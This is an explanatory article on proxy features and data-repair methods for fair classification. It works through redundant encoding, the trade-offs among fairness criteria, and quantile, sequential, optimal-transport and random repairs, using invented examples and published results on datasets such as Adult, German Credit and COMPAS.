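# Repairing proxy features for fair classification, and how the repairs have failed in practice

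## Why leaving out race or sex does not make a classifier fair

Proxy repair is a family of methods that change the data given to an automated decision system so that the data no longer reveal a person's race, sex or other protected attribute. Lenders, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or an inspection. Law or policy often forbids them to decide by race or sex, but deleting those columns to comply seldom removes the differences between groups, because other columns, such as postcode or employment history, carry much of the same information. These other columns are called proxies, and a repair keeps them in the data but changes their values. The best-known early method, quantile repair, dates from 2014, and recent methods change the internal representations of language models.

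Most of the systems in question are binary classifiers, which are rules that take facts about a person, called features, and return one of two answers, such as approve or refuse. A learning algorithm usually derives the rule from past cases, each consisting of features and a known outcome, called the label. For a lender, the label might be whether a past borrower repaid. If the label were instead whether a loan officer approved the application, the classifier would learn to copy the officers' decisions, including their prejudices. The classifier usually computes a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and the lender approves applicants who score above a threshold. S stands for the protected attribute.

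### How a model recovers a deleted attribute

In an invented city with two postcodes, North and South, 1,000 White and 1,000 Black residents apply for loans. Of the White applicants, 800 live in North and 200 in South; for the Black applicants, the numbers are reversed. Past records show that 60% of White and 40% of Black borrowers repay, and within each group the rate is the same in both postcodes. Postcode therefore does not help predict repayment once race is known.

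The lender deletes race and trains a model on postcode alone. In North, 480 White and 80 Black applicants would repay, which is 56% of the 1,000 people there. In South, 120 White and 320 Black applicants would repay, or 44%. With the threshold at one half, the model approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South, so 80% of White applicants get a loan but only 20% of Black applicants do. A model that kept race would have approved every White applicant and no Black applicants, so deleting race reduced the disparity but did not remove it. The postcode rule makes the right decision for 56% of applicants, compared with 50% if the lender approved everyone, and all of that gain comes from the link between postcode and race.

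The standard name for this is redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils" and defines it as replacing an explicit test for membership in a protected group with a test that is equivalent in practice. The paper presents it as the reason "fairness through blindness", the hope that ignoring sex or race is enough, fails. One example is a study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting the entry from his own profile would hide little. Another is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or not White. The paper adds that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

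In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued to a legal audience that some of the useful regularities data mining finds are existing patterns of exclusion, and that the resulting discrimination is usually unintended and hard to trace. Deleting the proxies too can make decisions less accurate, because accurate decisions often depend on features that correlate with S. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, conceded that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much, or when a feature is relevant enough to justify its use despite the correlation. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) also argued that a model trained without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones.

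Many weak proxies together can identify a person's group accurately. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals. Suppose each feature identifies a person's group correctly 55% of the time. If the features were independent within each group, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 84% of the time, and among 501 about 99%.

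*Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (Mervič, 2023) reports a small demonstration on the Adult data, US census records widely used to predict income. Mervič trained logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, and found that hiding the protected attribute, sex, left both the accuracy and the gap between groups almost unchanged. A second model could predict sex well from the remaining features. Sex was also the second least important feature in the income model, so the model had made little direct use of it.

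### How much the other features reveal

The majority-vote calculation assumes that features are independent, but real features overlap. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested how well features predict race, using the records of 5.2 million US primary-care patients who had reported their own race. They trained a model on names and addresses, then added age, insurance, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, for more than 1,000 features in all. They scored each version by the chance that it ranks a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. The added features raised the average score across groups only from 0.893 to 0.907. Models without names and addresses always scored lower, and predictions of race remained uncertain, especially for the smaller groups.

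Other data reveal more about race. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models identified patients' race from X-ray images with scores of 0.91 to 0.99. In other work they cite, models scored up to 0.83 on clinical notes from which more than 40 physicians could not identify race. Intuition about which features are proxies for race is also unreliable. In mortgage data from Boston, the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than the ZIP code did.

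The claim that any large data set reveals race almost perfectly is false for at least one large and detailed data set. But features that predict race less accurately can still lead to unequal outcomes. In the invented city, the postcode identifies an applicant's race correctly only 80% of the time, yet White applicants get loans at four times the rate of Black applicants.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure such gaps with a confusion matrix, a table that crosses a model's decisions with the true outcomes. The postcode rule yields one for each group. (A real lender would not know the bottom row, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

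| | White, would repay | White, would not | Black, would repay | Black, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 | 320 | 80 | 120 |
| Refused | 120 | 80 | 320 | 480 |

The main fairness criteria each require some rate computed from these numbers to be equal across groups.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 80% | 20% |
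| Equalized odds | Approvals among those who would repay (true positive rate) | 80% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | Approvals among those who would not repay (false positive rate) | 80% | 20% |
| Calibration, for yes-or-no decisions | Repayment among the approved | 60% | 40% |
| Calibration, for yes-or-no decisions | Repayment among the refused | 60% | 40% |

The disparate impact ratio measures demographic parity by dividing the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's, which here gives 20/80, or 0.25. The usual benchmark is the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact, as Swisher explains in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned this rule of thumb into the mathematical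 target of their repair in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to select people from each group at the same rate, regardless of who is qualified. A company could meet this requirement by hiring carefully from one group and carelessly from another. The careless hires would then do worse and appear to confirm a prejudice against their group. Dwork and colleagues warned of the same self-fulfilling pattern. Equalized odds addresses this problem by comparing only people with the same true outcome, but it is only as reliable as the label that records the outcome.

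Calibration applies most naturally to scores. Among people given a score of 56%, about 56% should repay, whichever group they belong to. The postcode model passes this test for the city as a whole but fails it within each group, because White applicants in North repay at 60% and Black applicants there at 40%. The model that kept race would pass within each group, because it would give every White applicant a score of 60% and every Black applicant 40%, which match the groups' average repayment rates. It would then lend only to White applicants. As *Classification* points out, ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores when the features reveal group membership, so requiring calibration often changes little.

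### Why no useful model meets every criterion

Suppose the lender buys better data and builds a model that approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. Equalized odds now holds exactly. But the model approves 560 White applicants and 440 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold. Of those approved, 86% of White borrowers and 73% of Black borrowers repay.

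The cause is arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group who would repay. The group's approval rate is then

approval rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but a different *p*, their approval rates must differ, unless TPR equals FPR and the model cannot tell good borrowers from bad. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. If both groups had the same share of approvals, the same repayment rate among the approved and the same rate among the refused, their overall repayment rates would have to match, and by assumption they do not. Equalized odds and calibration conflict in any model that makes mistakes, since the repayment rate among the approved depends on *p* as well as on TPR and FPR. *Classification* gives the general proofs.

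A complete repair leaves the features with no information about the protected attribute S, so approval rates are equal across groups, which is demographic parity. If the groups' true rates differ, the repaired model cannot satisfy calibration, and it cannot satisfy equalized odds unless it has no predictive value.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment (deciding by the protected attribute itself or with intent to discriminate) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification). The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from requiring workers to pass intelligence tests and hold high school diplomas. These requirements correlated strongly with race, and the company had not shown that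 they were related to the job. Unequal selection rates are not illegal in themselves, since an employer can plead business necessity. The doctrine is now losing federal support. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the EEOC's reading of it unconstitutional, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported in December that the agency had approved a rule withdrawing the guidelines that contain the 80% rule.

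A model builder has to ignore S to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact, as Cofone describes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. Cofone proposes modifying the training data before training any model on it. It is harder to say whether this avoids disparate treatment, particularly after *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Court limited what an employer may do to avoid a disparate impact.

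### Data, training or outputs

A developer can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing, which includes proxy repair, changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal approval rates. It can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness, because the algorithm optimises both at once, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and each method usually works only with certain kinds of model. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. It therefore works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. The common objection is that it explicitly treats people differently by group.

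Changing the data was appealing because its guarantee does not depend on the model. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no computation on a data set can yield more information about S than the data already contain. If the repaired features, taken together, are independent of S, then every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity. A data owner could therefore repair a data set once and give it to a lender whose methods are secret. The guarantee covers only approval rates, so a model trained on repaired data may still pick the wrong people within each group.

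Feldman and colleagues repaired the features and left the labels unchanged. They credited this choice for the accuracy they achieved, because it let them use any strong classifier.

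## The first quantile repair, 2014–2015

Feldman and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2014. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who led the team, presented it in August 2015 at a data-mining conference in Sydney, according to the University of Utah. The paper describes a test of whether a data set could lead any classifier to fail the 80% rule, and a method for repairing data sets that fail the test.

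The paper describes the problem using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice, who might be an employer, makes decisions with a secret algorithm that she says does not use S. Bob has to check whether her decisions could have a disparate impact, using only the data. If he cannot predict S from the other features, no algorithm that uses only those features can select the two groups at very different rates. Bob does not need to know what Alice is trying to predict, so one test covers any outcome she might choose. If the data fail the test, Alice can ask for a repaired version. Unlike the test, the repair assumes that she is telling the truth about not using S.

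### Testing a data set

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well Bob can predict S. If 90% of applicants are men, he is right 90% of the time by always guessing "man", without looking at the features. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by averaging the error rates in the two groups. Always guessing "man" has an error rate of 0 for men and 1 for women, so its balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

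The balanced error rate also has a direct link to selection rates. Suppose Alice selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share *q* of the other group. Bob can turn her decisions into guesses about S: he guesses that everyone she selects is from the advantaged group and everyone she rejects is from the disadvantaged group. He is then wrong about a share β of the disadvantaged group and 1 − *q* of the advantaged group, so

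balanced error rate = (β + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 1/2 − (*q* − β) / 2.

Alice fails the 80% rule, as the paper defines it, if β/*q* is 0.8 or less. This means that *q* is at least 1.25β, so the gap *q* − β is at least β/4. Bob's error is then at most

1/2 − β/8.

Bob can therefore use any decision rule that fails the 80% rule to predict S at least this well. If the best predictor of S has a higher error, no decision rule that selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can fail the 80% rule.

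Suppose Alice selects 30% of the disadvantaged group and 37.5% of the other group, which is the limit under the 80% rule. Bob's guesses are then wrong for 30% of the first group and 62.5% of the second, an average of 46.25%. To pass the test, her data must be so uninformative that nobody can predict S with a balanced error rate of 0.4625 or less. This is a demanding standard, because random guessing gives 0.5. In the invented city, the lender approves 20% of Black applicants, which puts the threshold at 0.475. Postcode predicts race there with a balanced error rate of 0.2, so the data fail by a wide margin.

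The converse also holds. If Bob can predict S well, Alice could fail the 80% rule by selecting exactly the people his predictor places in the advantaged group. A failed test therefore shows that some classifier trained on the data could have a disparate impact, though Alice's own may not.

The original theorem assigns a single β to the data set, but different classifiers select different shares of the disadvantaged group. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) restated the theorem for one classifier at a time, with β as that classifier's own selection rate for the disadvantaged group. A certificate calculated for β = 0.3 also covers rules that select more than 30% of that group, because the threshold falls as β rises, but it does not cover stricter rules. For example, an employer who hires 2% of the disadvantaged group and 5% of the other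 has a disparate impact ratio of 0.4, yet those decisions predict S with a balanced error rate of 0.485.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that, in general, a classifier can have a severe disparate impact while its balanced error rate is arbitrarily close to 0.5. A fixed threshold on that error rate can therefore establish disparate impact but cannot rule it out. If decisions predict S with a balanced error rate of 0.4 or less, the disparate impact ratio is always 0.8 or less, whatever the selection rates. Feldman and colleagues saw that a company could exploit the dependence on β by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which would lower β and make discrimination harder to detect.

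Bob also has to find the best predictor, or get close to it. del Barrio and colleagues showed that the lowest possible balanced error rate is

1/2 × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups' chances of falling in any one set of feature values. In the invented city, 80% of White and 20% of Black applicants live in North, so TV is 0.6 and the lowest possible error is 0.2. With many features nobody can calculate TV so easily, and Bob has to train a classifier and see how well it does.

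Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, and weighted the groups so that each counted equally. Minimising the balanced error rate exactly is computationally intractable, so they minimised an approximation. A trained classifier gives only a lower bound on how predictable S is, so if Bob's classifier is weak, he may certify data that should have failed. Feldman and colleagues present this dependence on the classifier as an advantage, because the test will improve as algorithms get better at finding subtle proxies.

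Sampling error is a further problem. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its definition of disparate impact ignores statistical significance, though it advises using the lowest plausible value of β to be cautious. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, worked out how uncertain the ratio is. In a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants, they estimated a ratio of 0.77 by national origin, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

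### Repairing one feature

A data owner could hide S perfectly by replacing every value with zero, but the data would then be useless. Quantile repair keeps the order of people within each group, so Alice can still prefer stronger applicants to weaker ones.

Take one numerical feature, such as a test score. For a person in group *s* with the value *y*, the repair first finds the person's rank, F<sub>s</sub>(*y*), which is the share of group *s* with values no higher than *y*. The inverse function F<sub>s</sub>⁻¹(*u*) gives the value that group *s* has at rank *u*. At every rank, the repair takes the median of these values across the groups:

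F<sub>A</sub>⁻¹(*u*) = median over *s* of F<sub>s</sub>⁻¹(*u*).

This defines a new distribution, A, which serves as the common target. The repair then replaces *y* with the value at the same rank in A:

ȳ = F<sub>A</sub>⁻¹(F<sub>s</sub>(*y*)).

Someone at the 90th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 90th percentile of A. The repaired feature has the same distribution in every group, so on its own it no longer carries information about S.

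The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so the repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

| Position within own group | Woman's score | Man's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 750 | 500 | 625 |
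| One above | 650 | 450 | 550 |
| At the mean | 550 | 400 | 475 |
| One below | 450 | 350 | 400 |

The paper's caption places the scores of 750, 500 and 625 at the 95th percentile. These scores are two standard deviations above their means, which is the 97.7th percentile in a bell-shaped distribution. The scores at the 95th percentile would be about 714, 482 and 598.

Suppose a college admits everyone who scores above 550. With the original scores, it admits half of the women and about one man in 740. With the repaired scores, it admits 16% of each group. But the repair changes a woman's score of 500 to 437.5 and a man's score of 500 to 625. The adjustment requires knowing each new applicant's sex, and scoring people relative to their own group also raises a legal problem.

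Feldman and colleagues chose the median because it changes the data as little as possible, as measured by the earth-mover distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other: the amount of earth multiplied by how far it has to travel. For a single numerical feature, the cheapest method is to match values by rank, so the distance between distributions P and Q is the average gap between their values at the same rank:

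d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F<sub>P</sub>⁻¹(*u*) − F<sub>Q</sub>⁻¹(*u*)| d*u*.

The best target has the smallest total distance from all the groups. This distance is a sum over ranks, so minimizing it at each rank minimizes the total. The median of a set of numbers has the smallest total distance from them, so the best target takes the median of the groups' values at each rank. In the test-score example, the repair moves people in each group by about 75 points on average.

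The calculation weights all groups equally, regardless of size. With only two groups, any target between the two distributions requires the same total movement as the median, including one that leaves the men's scores unchanged and moves the women's to match them. The midpoint is the unique best choice if the measure uses squared distances, as in the work of del Barrio and colleagues. Their target is the average of the groups' values at each rank, which generally differs from the median when there are three or more groups.

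Real groups differ in size, so their ranks do not match one to one. The repair therefore divided each group into as many buckets as the smallest group had members, and used the median of each bucket to represent it. In a data set of 100 women and 300 men, the men would be divided into 100 buckets of three, and all three men in a bucket would get the same repaired value.

The groups can be defined by a variable that correlates with S instead of by S itself. The paper's example is the Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law ranks students within their school, and school correlates with race.

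### Partial repair

Full repair can make predictions less accurate, so the paper also offers two methods of partial repair. In both, a number λ sets the amount of repair, from 0 (unchanged data) to 1 (full repair).

Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the distance to its fully repaired value. In terms of the values at each rank,

F̄<sub>s</sub>⁻¹(*u*) = (1 − λ) F<sub>s</sub>⁻¹(*u*) + λ F<sub>A</sub>⁻¹(*u*).

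With λ = 0.5, a man's score of 500 becomes 562.5, halfway to 625, and a woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, and the earth-mover distance from the original data is exactly λ times the distance for a full repair. The disparate impact ratio does not improve in the same proportion, however. For the college that admits everyone above 550, the results would be:

| λ | Women admitted | Men admitted | Ratio |
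|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 12.8% | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 17.5% | 14.3% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |

In this example, a half repair (λ = 0.5) leaves the college far short of the 80% rule, and the college does not pass until λ is close to 0.95. This is because the groups' means differ by much more than the spread of the men's scores, and a high cut-off magnifies the effect of any remaining difference on admission rates. A user therefore has to choose λ by trying several values and measuring the results.

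Combinatorial repair counts steps through the values that occur in the data instead of measuring distance. If a full repair would move a score from 500 to 625, and the recorded scores in that range were 500, 510, 520, 610 and 625, half a repair would move it two of the four steps, to 520. This suits features such as the number of children, for which 1.5 makes no sense, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. The paper conjectures but does not prove that a larger λ always makes the data fairer under this method.

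Geometric repair is now part of standard software through *fairmodels*, an R package by Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021). They describe a repair that changes each person's age but keeps the age order within each group.

### Results on three data sets

Feldman and colleagues tested their methods on three data sets that later research has used repeatedly.

The Ricci data come from *Ricci v. DeStefano* and cover 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. S is race, which the authors grouped into White and non-White. A combined score of at least 70 made a candidate eligible for promotion, and the authors treated everyone eligible as promoted.

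German Credit describes 1,000 people, each labelled a good or bad credit risk. S is age, split at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination with that split.

Adult, the census data set, covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. S is sex. Besse and colleagues calculated that, before any repair, women in the data set were 0.36 times as likely as men to earn more than $50,000.

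The experiments used ten repaired versions of each data set for each partial method, with λ rising in steps of 0.1. They tested three classifiers: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class. The measure of usefulness, called utility, was one minus the balanced error rate for predicting the outcome. A utility of 50% is no better than guessing.

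The certification test mostly worked. No data set that passed had a ratio far below 0.8, and the few wrong certificates were very close to the threshold. The paper attributes them to errors in the estimates of β. Every data set that failed had at least one classifier with a ratio near or below 0.8.

On Adult, naive Bayes's balanced error rate for predicting sex reached 0.5 and stayed there, but the ratio for predicted income kept changing as the repair went further. The paper attributes this to the error being unable to exceed 0.5 while the fairness of the income predictions can still improve. But if 0.5 had been the lowest error any classifier could achieve, the features would have contained no information about sex, and every classifier would already have had a ratio of 1, apart from sampling noise. Naive Bayes was probably too weak to find the information that remained, which is the main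 risk in relying on a trained classifier for a certificate.

The repair brought all three data sets from below the 80% rule's threshold to above it, but the loss of utility varied greatly. On Adult, full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired model met the fairness target but could no longer separate good risks from bad ones. The authors suspected that the data set's credit decisions were the cause, since other fairness methods lost accuracy on it in the same way.

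Geometric and combinatorial repair gave similar results. Some partly repaired data produced ratios above 1, which the authors considered unfair to the majority.

Utility also depends on whether the labels are right. The Ricci data have no record of who later became a good officer, so the experiment used the original pass mark as the truth. The unrepaired exam was therefore perfectly accurate by definition, and any loss of utility meant only that the repair had changed who passed. The paper adds that lower accuracy may be desirable if the old accuracy came from copying discriminatory decisions.

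The authors also repaired the Adult data set for sex and race together, treating each of the four combinations as a group. Utility fell by about as much as it did in the worse of the two single-attribute repairs. They attributed this partly to the data set being large enough to include enough people in each group. They measured fairness by averaging the ratios of three groups (White women, non-White men and non-White women) against White men, and an average can hide a low ratio for one group.

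"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" compared its repair with three earlier fairness methods on German Credit and Adult, and reported better accuracy at every level of fairness. Some of this advantage probably came from the classifiers. Even before any repair, the paper's logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the baseline logistic regression for the earlier methods. The paper suggested that weighting the two outcomes equally might explain the difference. The comparison therefore does not show how much the repair contributed.

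### Limits of the first method

Quantile repair requires values that have an order, so it can work on income or years of schooling but not on marital status. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues deleted every unordered categorical feature before repairing the rest, so their results on the Adult dataset reflect both the deletion and the repair.

That deletion may have mattered a great deal. When the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) applied an IBM implementation of the repair to Adult, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.186, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 85.0%. Deleting the sex column alone narrowed the gap slightly more, to 0.174. CDEI thought the repair probably did so little because features closely tied to sex, such as marital status, were still in the data, and noted that others had obtained better results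 by also removing some features. It also described a simpler use of the same idea, which it credited to Hardt, who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. This version repairs the finished model's scores instead of its inputs. A score is a single number, so one repair equalises its distribution across the groups.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016), which shares three authors with the original paper, extended the repair to categories. For each category, the method takes the median of the groups' shares as the target and changes as few records as possible to reach it. If 70% of men and 50% of women are married, the target is 60%, so the method relabels any one in seven married men as unmarried and any one in five unmarried women as married. Choosing people arbitrarily may be acceptable for the paper's main purpose, which was to measure how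 much an existing model relies on an attribute by hiding that attribute and recording the drop in accuracy, but it is harder to defend when a lender uses the altered records to decide who gets a loan.

Results also depended heavily on the choice of classifier, and the original paper called for a systematic study of why. The same three researchers took this up in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018). They ran the repair and several competing methods on ten random divisions of each data set into training and test data. Both fairness and accuracy varied considerably from one division to another, and no method was best on every data set. They concluded that testing on a single division, a common practice until then, was not enough. With support vector machines, the repair was more accurate when they merged all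 the non-White groups into one. They suspected that larger groups let the repair preserve more useful information.

The original method repairs each column separately, so S may still be predictable from combinations of columns. Adler and colleagues acknowledged that a method that works on one feature at a time may not remove all of an attribute's influence.

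## Repairing several features together, from 2017

Suppose an employer records whether each applicant has a degree and whether they have a driving licence. In group A, half of the applicants have both and half have neither. In group B, half have only a degree and half have only a licence. Half of each group therefore has a degree and half has a licence, so quantile repair applied to each column separately leaves the data unchanged. But the two columns together reveal everyone's group, because applicants in group A have both qualifications or neither, while those in group B have exactly one. An employer that requires both would hire half of group A and nobody from group B.

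Column-by-column repair equalises each feature's marginal distribution across groups, but hiding the group requires equalising the joint distribution, which describes all the features together.

### Ranking people within narrower groups

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, kept the ranks of quantile repair but calculated them within narrower groups. The first feature gets an ordinary repair. For the second, the method ranks each person only against people in the same group who have the same repaired value of the first feature. For the third, it compares people who match on group and on both earlier repaired features, and so on. The repaired value of feature *j* is

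x̃<sub>j</sub> = F<sub>j</sub>⁻¹(F<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub> | *s*, x̃<sub>1</sub>, …, x̃<sub>j−1</sub>)).

This is the quantile-repair formula, with ranks computed within the narrow group and the whole population's distribution as the target. Each repaired feature is then independent of S and of every feature repaired before it, so the full set of repaired features is independent of S.

Yes-or-no features need an extra step because everyone with the same value ties for the same rank. Johndrow and Lum break the ties by drawing each person's rank at random. If 70% of a narrow group has the value 0, a person with a 0 draws a rank between 0 and 0.7, and a person with a 1 draws a rank between 0.7 and 1. A fixed rule would hide nothing, because it would move all the zeros to one value and all the ones to another.

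In the employer's data, the method leaves the degree column unchanged and then repairs the licence column, starting with people in group A without a degree. None of them has a licence, so the method gives each person a random rank between 0 and 1, which produces a licence value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same happens in the other three narrow groups, so the licence column becomes random for everyone. Group membership can no longer be inferred from the repaired data, but all information about licences is lost too. Repairing the columns in the opposite order would keep the licences and randomise the degrees. Johndrow and Lum treat the order as arbitrary. They made 50 repaired data sets and averaged the predictions to limit the effect of chance on individuals.

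They first tested the method on 10,000 simulated people with two features, where the second depended on the first much more strongly in one group. After column-by-column repair, a linear regression still gave that group a longer tail of high predictions. After the sequential repair, the two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution.

Johndrow and Lum's main application used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They repaired six features (age, sex and four counts of earlier offences) and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict re-arrest within two years. The distribution of predicted risk became nearly identical across races. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random re-arrested person above a random person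 who was not re-arrested, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 on the same data.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before repair | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate after repair | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Re-arrest rate among those flagged, before repair | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Re-arrest rate among those flagged, after repair | 75% | 63% | 65% |

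The false positive rates moved closer together, but the re-arrest rates among people flagged as risky moved further apart. Johndrow and Lum accepted this because they distrusted re-arrest as a label. They cited evidence that Black and White people use drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of White drug users. The AUC relies on the same label, so it is also a doubtful measure of how much the repair reduced predictive accuracy.

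The guarantee depends on estimating the ranks correctly. Few people share both a group and the same values for five other features, so Johndrow and Lum fitted a separate regression model for almost every feature. If one of these models is wrong, information about S remains in the data. They advised against automating the model fitting, and their check for remaining information covered only pairs of variables. In *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (2019), He, Burghardt and Lerman objected that the number of groups doubles with each additional yes-or-no protected attribute, so the method needs exponentially more data. Regression models reduce this problem by pooling data across groups, but they assume that the groups follow a common pattern.

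Features repaired sequentially are also harder to explain than features repaired column by column. Column-by-column repair turns the number of prior arrests into a race-adjusted number. Sequential repair turns it into a measure of how high a person's number of prior arrests is for someone of their race and repaired age.

### Moving whole records

Records with two features have no natural order to rank them by. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, uses distances instead of ranks. A transport map is a rule that gives each record in a group a new position, so that the moved records follow a chosen target distribution. The optimal map does this with the smallest average squared distance between old and new positions, and for a single feature it matches values by rank. The square root of that smallest average is the Wasserstein-2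 distance, W₂, which is closely related to the earth-mover distance.

del Barrio and colleagues used the Wasserstein barycentre as the target. This is the distribution ν that minimises

π₀ W₂²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W₂²(μ₁, ν),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the distributions of the two groups' records and π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. To reach it, the repair pairs the records of one group with those of the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. It then moves both members of each pair to the same point between them, closer to the larger group's record.

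In the employer's data, every record in group A is equally far from both kinds of record in group B, so two pairings are equally good. One pairs (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0). If the groups are the same size, the repaired records in both are (0, ½) and (1, ½), so everyone keeps their degree value and gets a licence value of ½. The other pairing keeps the licence values and changes every degree value to ½. As with the sequential method, the employer loses one of the two facts when the repair hides the group.

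Groups of different sizes cannot be matched one to one. If group A has two members and group B has three, each member of A has to be matched with one and a half members of B. The simplest solution moves each person to the average of their possible positions, but this leaves the groups with different sets of values. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each person into several weighted copies, one for each match, which makes the two distributions identical. A lender would then hold several versions of the same applicant and might reach a different decision on each.

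They also proved a limit on the loss of accuracy, provided that the probability of the outcome changes gradually with the features. Compared with the best classifier that sees the original features and S, the best one on the repaired data has an extra error of at most a constant times the square root of the quantity that the barycentre minimises. This is a reason to choose the barycentre, but it does not rule out a lower error with another target.

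They tested the repairs on five numerical features of the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute S. They trained the models on the original data and repaired only the 2,500 test records.

| Repair | Logistic regression: ratio | Logistic regression: error | Random forest: ratio | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20.6% | 0.48 | 16.8% |
| Column by column | 0.94 | 21.3% | 1.09 | 21.5% |
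| Joint, with averaging | 0.94 | 21.8% | 1.10 | 22.7% |
| Joint, with weighted copies | 1.00 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% |

Column-by-column repair did almost as well as joint repair. Its ratios were close to 1, and both 95% confidence intervals included 1. The weighted copies gave a ratio of exactly 1 because del Barrio and colleagues calculated the repair on the same people they tested, so this result does not show how well the repair would work on new applicants. Joint repair's lower error is better evidence in its favor, although the advantage was only about half a point for logistic regression and one point for the random forest.

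Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) describes a repair that does not need each person's group label, but it handles only one protected attribute with two values. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) aims to make features independent of S only among people who share some other attribute, and learns the transport maps from small research data sets. According to *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), this weaker goal requires less change to the data.

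### Replacing records at random

Geometric repair, which moves every value only part of the way, can fail to hide S at all. Del Barrio and colleagues showed this with two groups whose values do not overlap. Suppose one group's values are spread evenly between 5 and 6 and the other's between −6 and −5. With λ = 0.9, geometric repair moves the first group to between 0.05 and 1.05 and the second to between −1.05 and −0.05, so everyone's group can still be read from the sign of their value.

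Their alternative, random repair, replaces a person's whole record with its fully repaired version with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At least a share λ of each group then follows the common distribution, so the total variation distance between the groups is at most 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, nobody can predict S with a balanced error rate below 0.45, however many features there are. For a fixed classifier, the error is a weighted average of its errors on original and fully repaired data, so a user can calculate the error for any λ from those two numbers.

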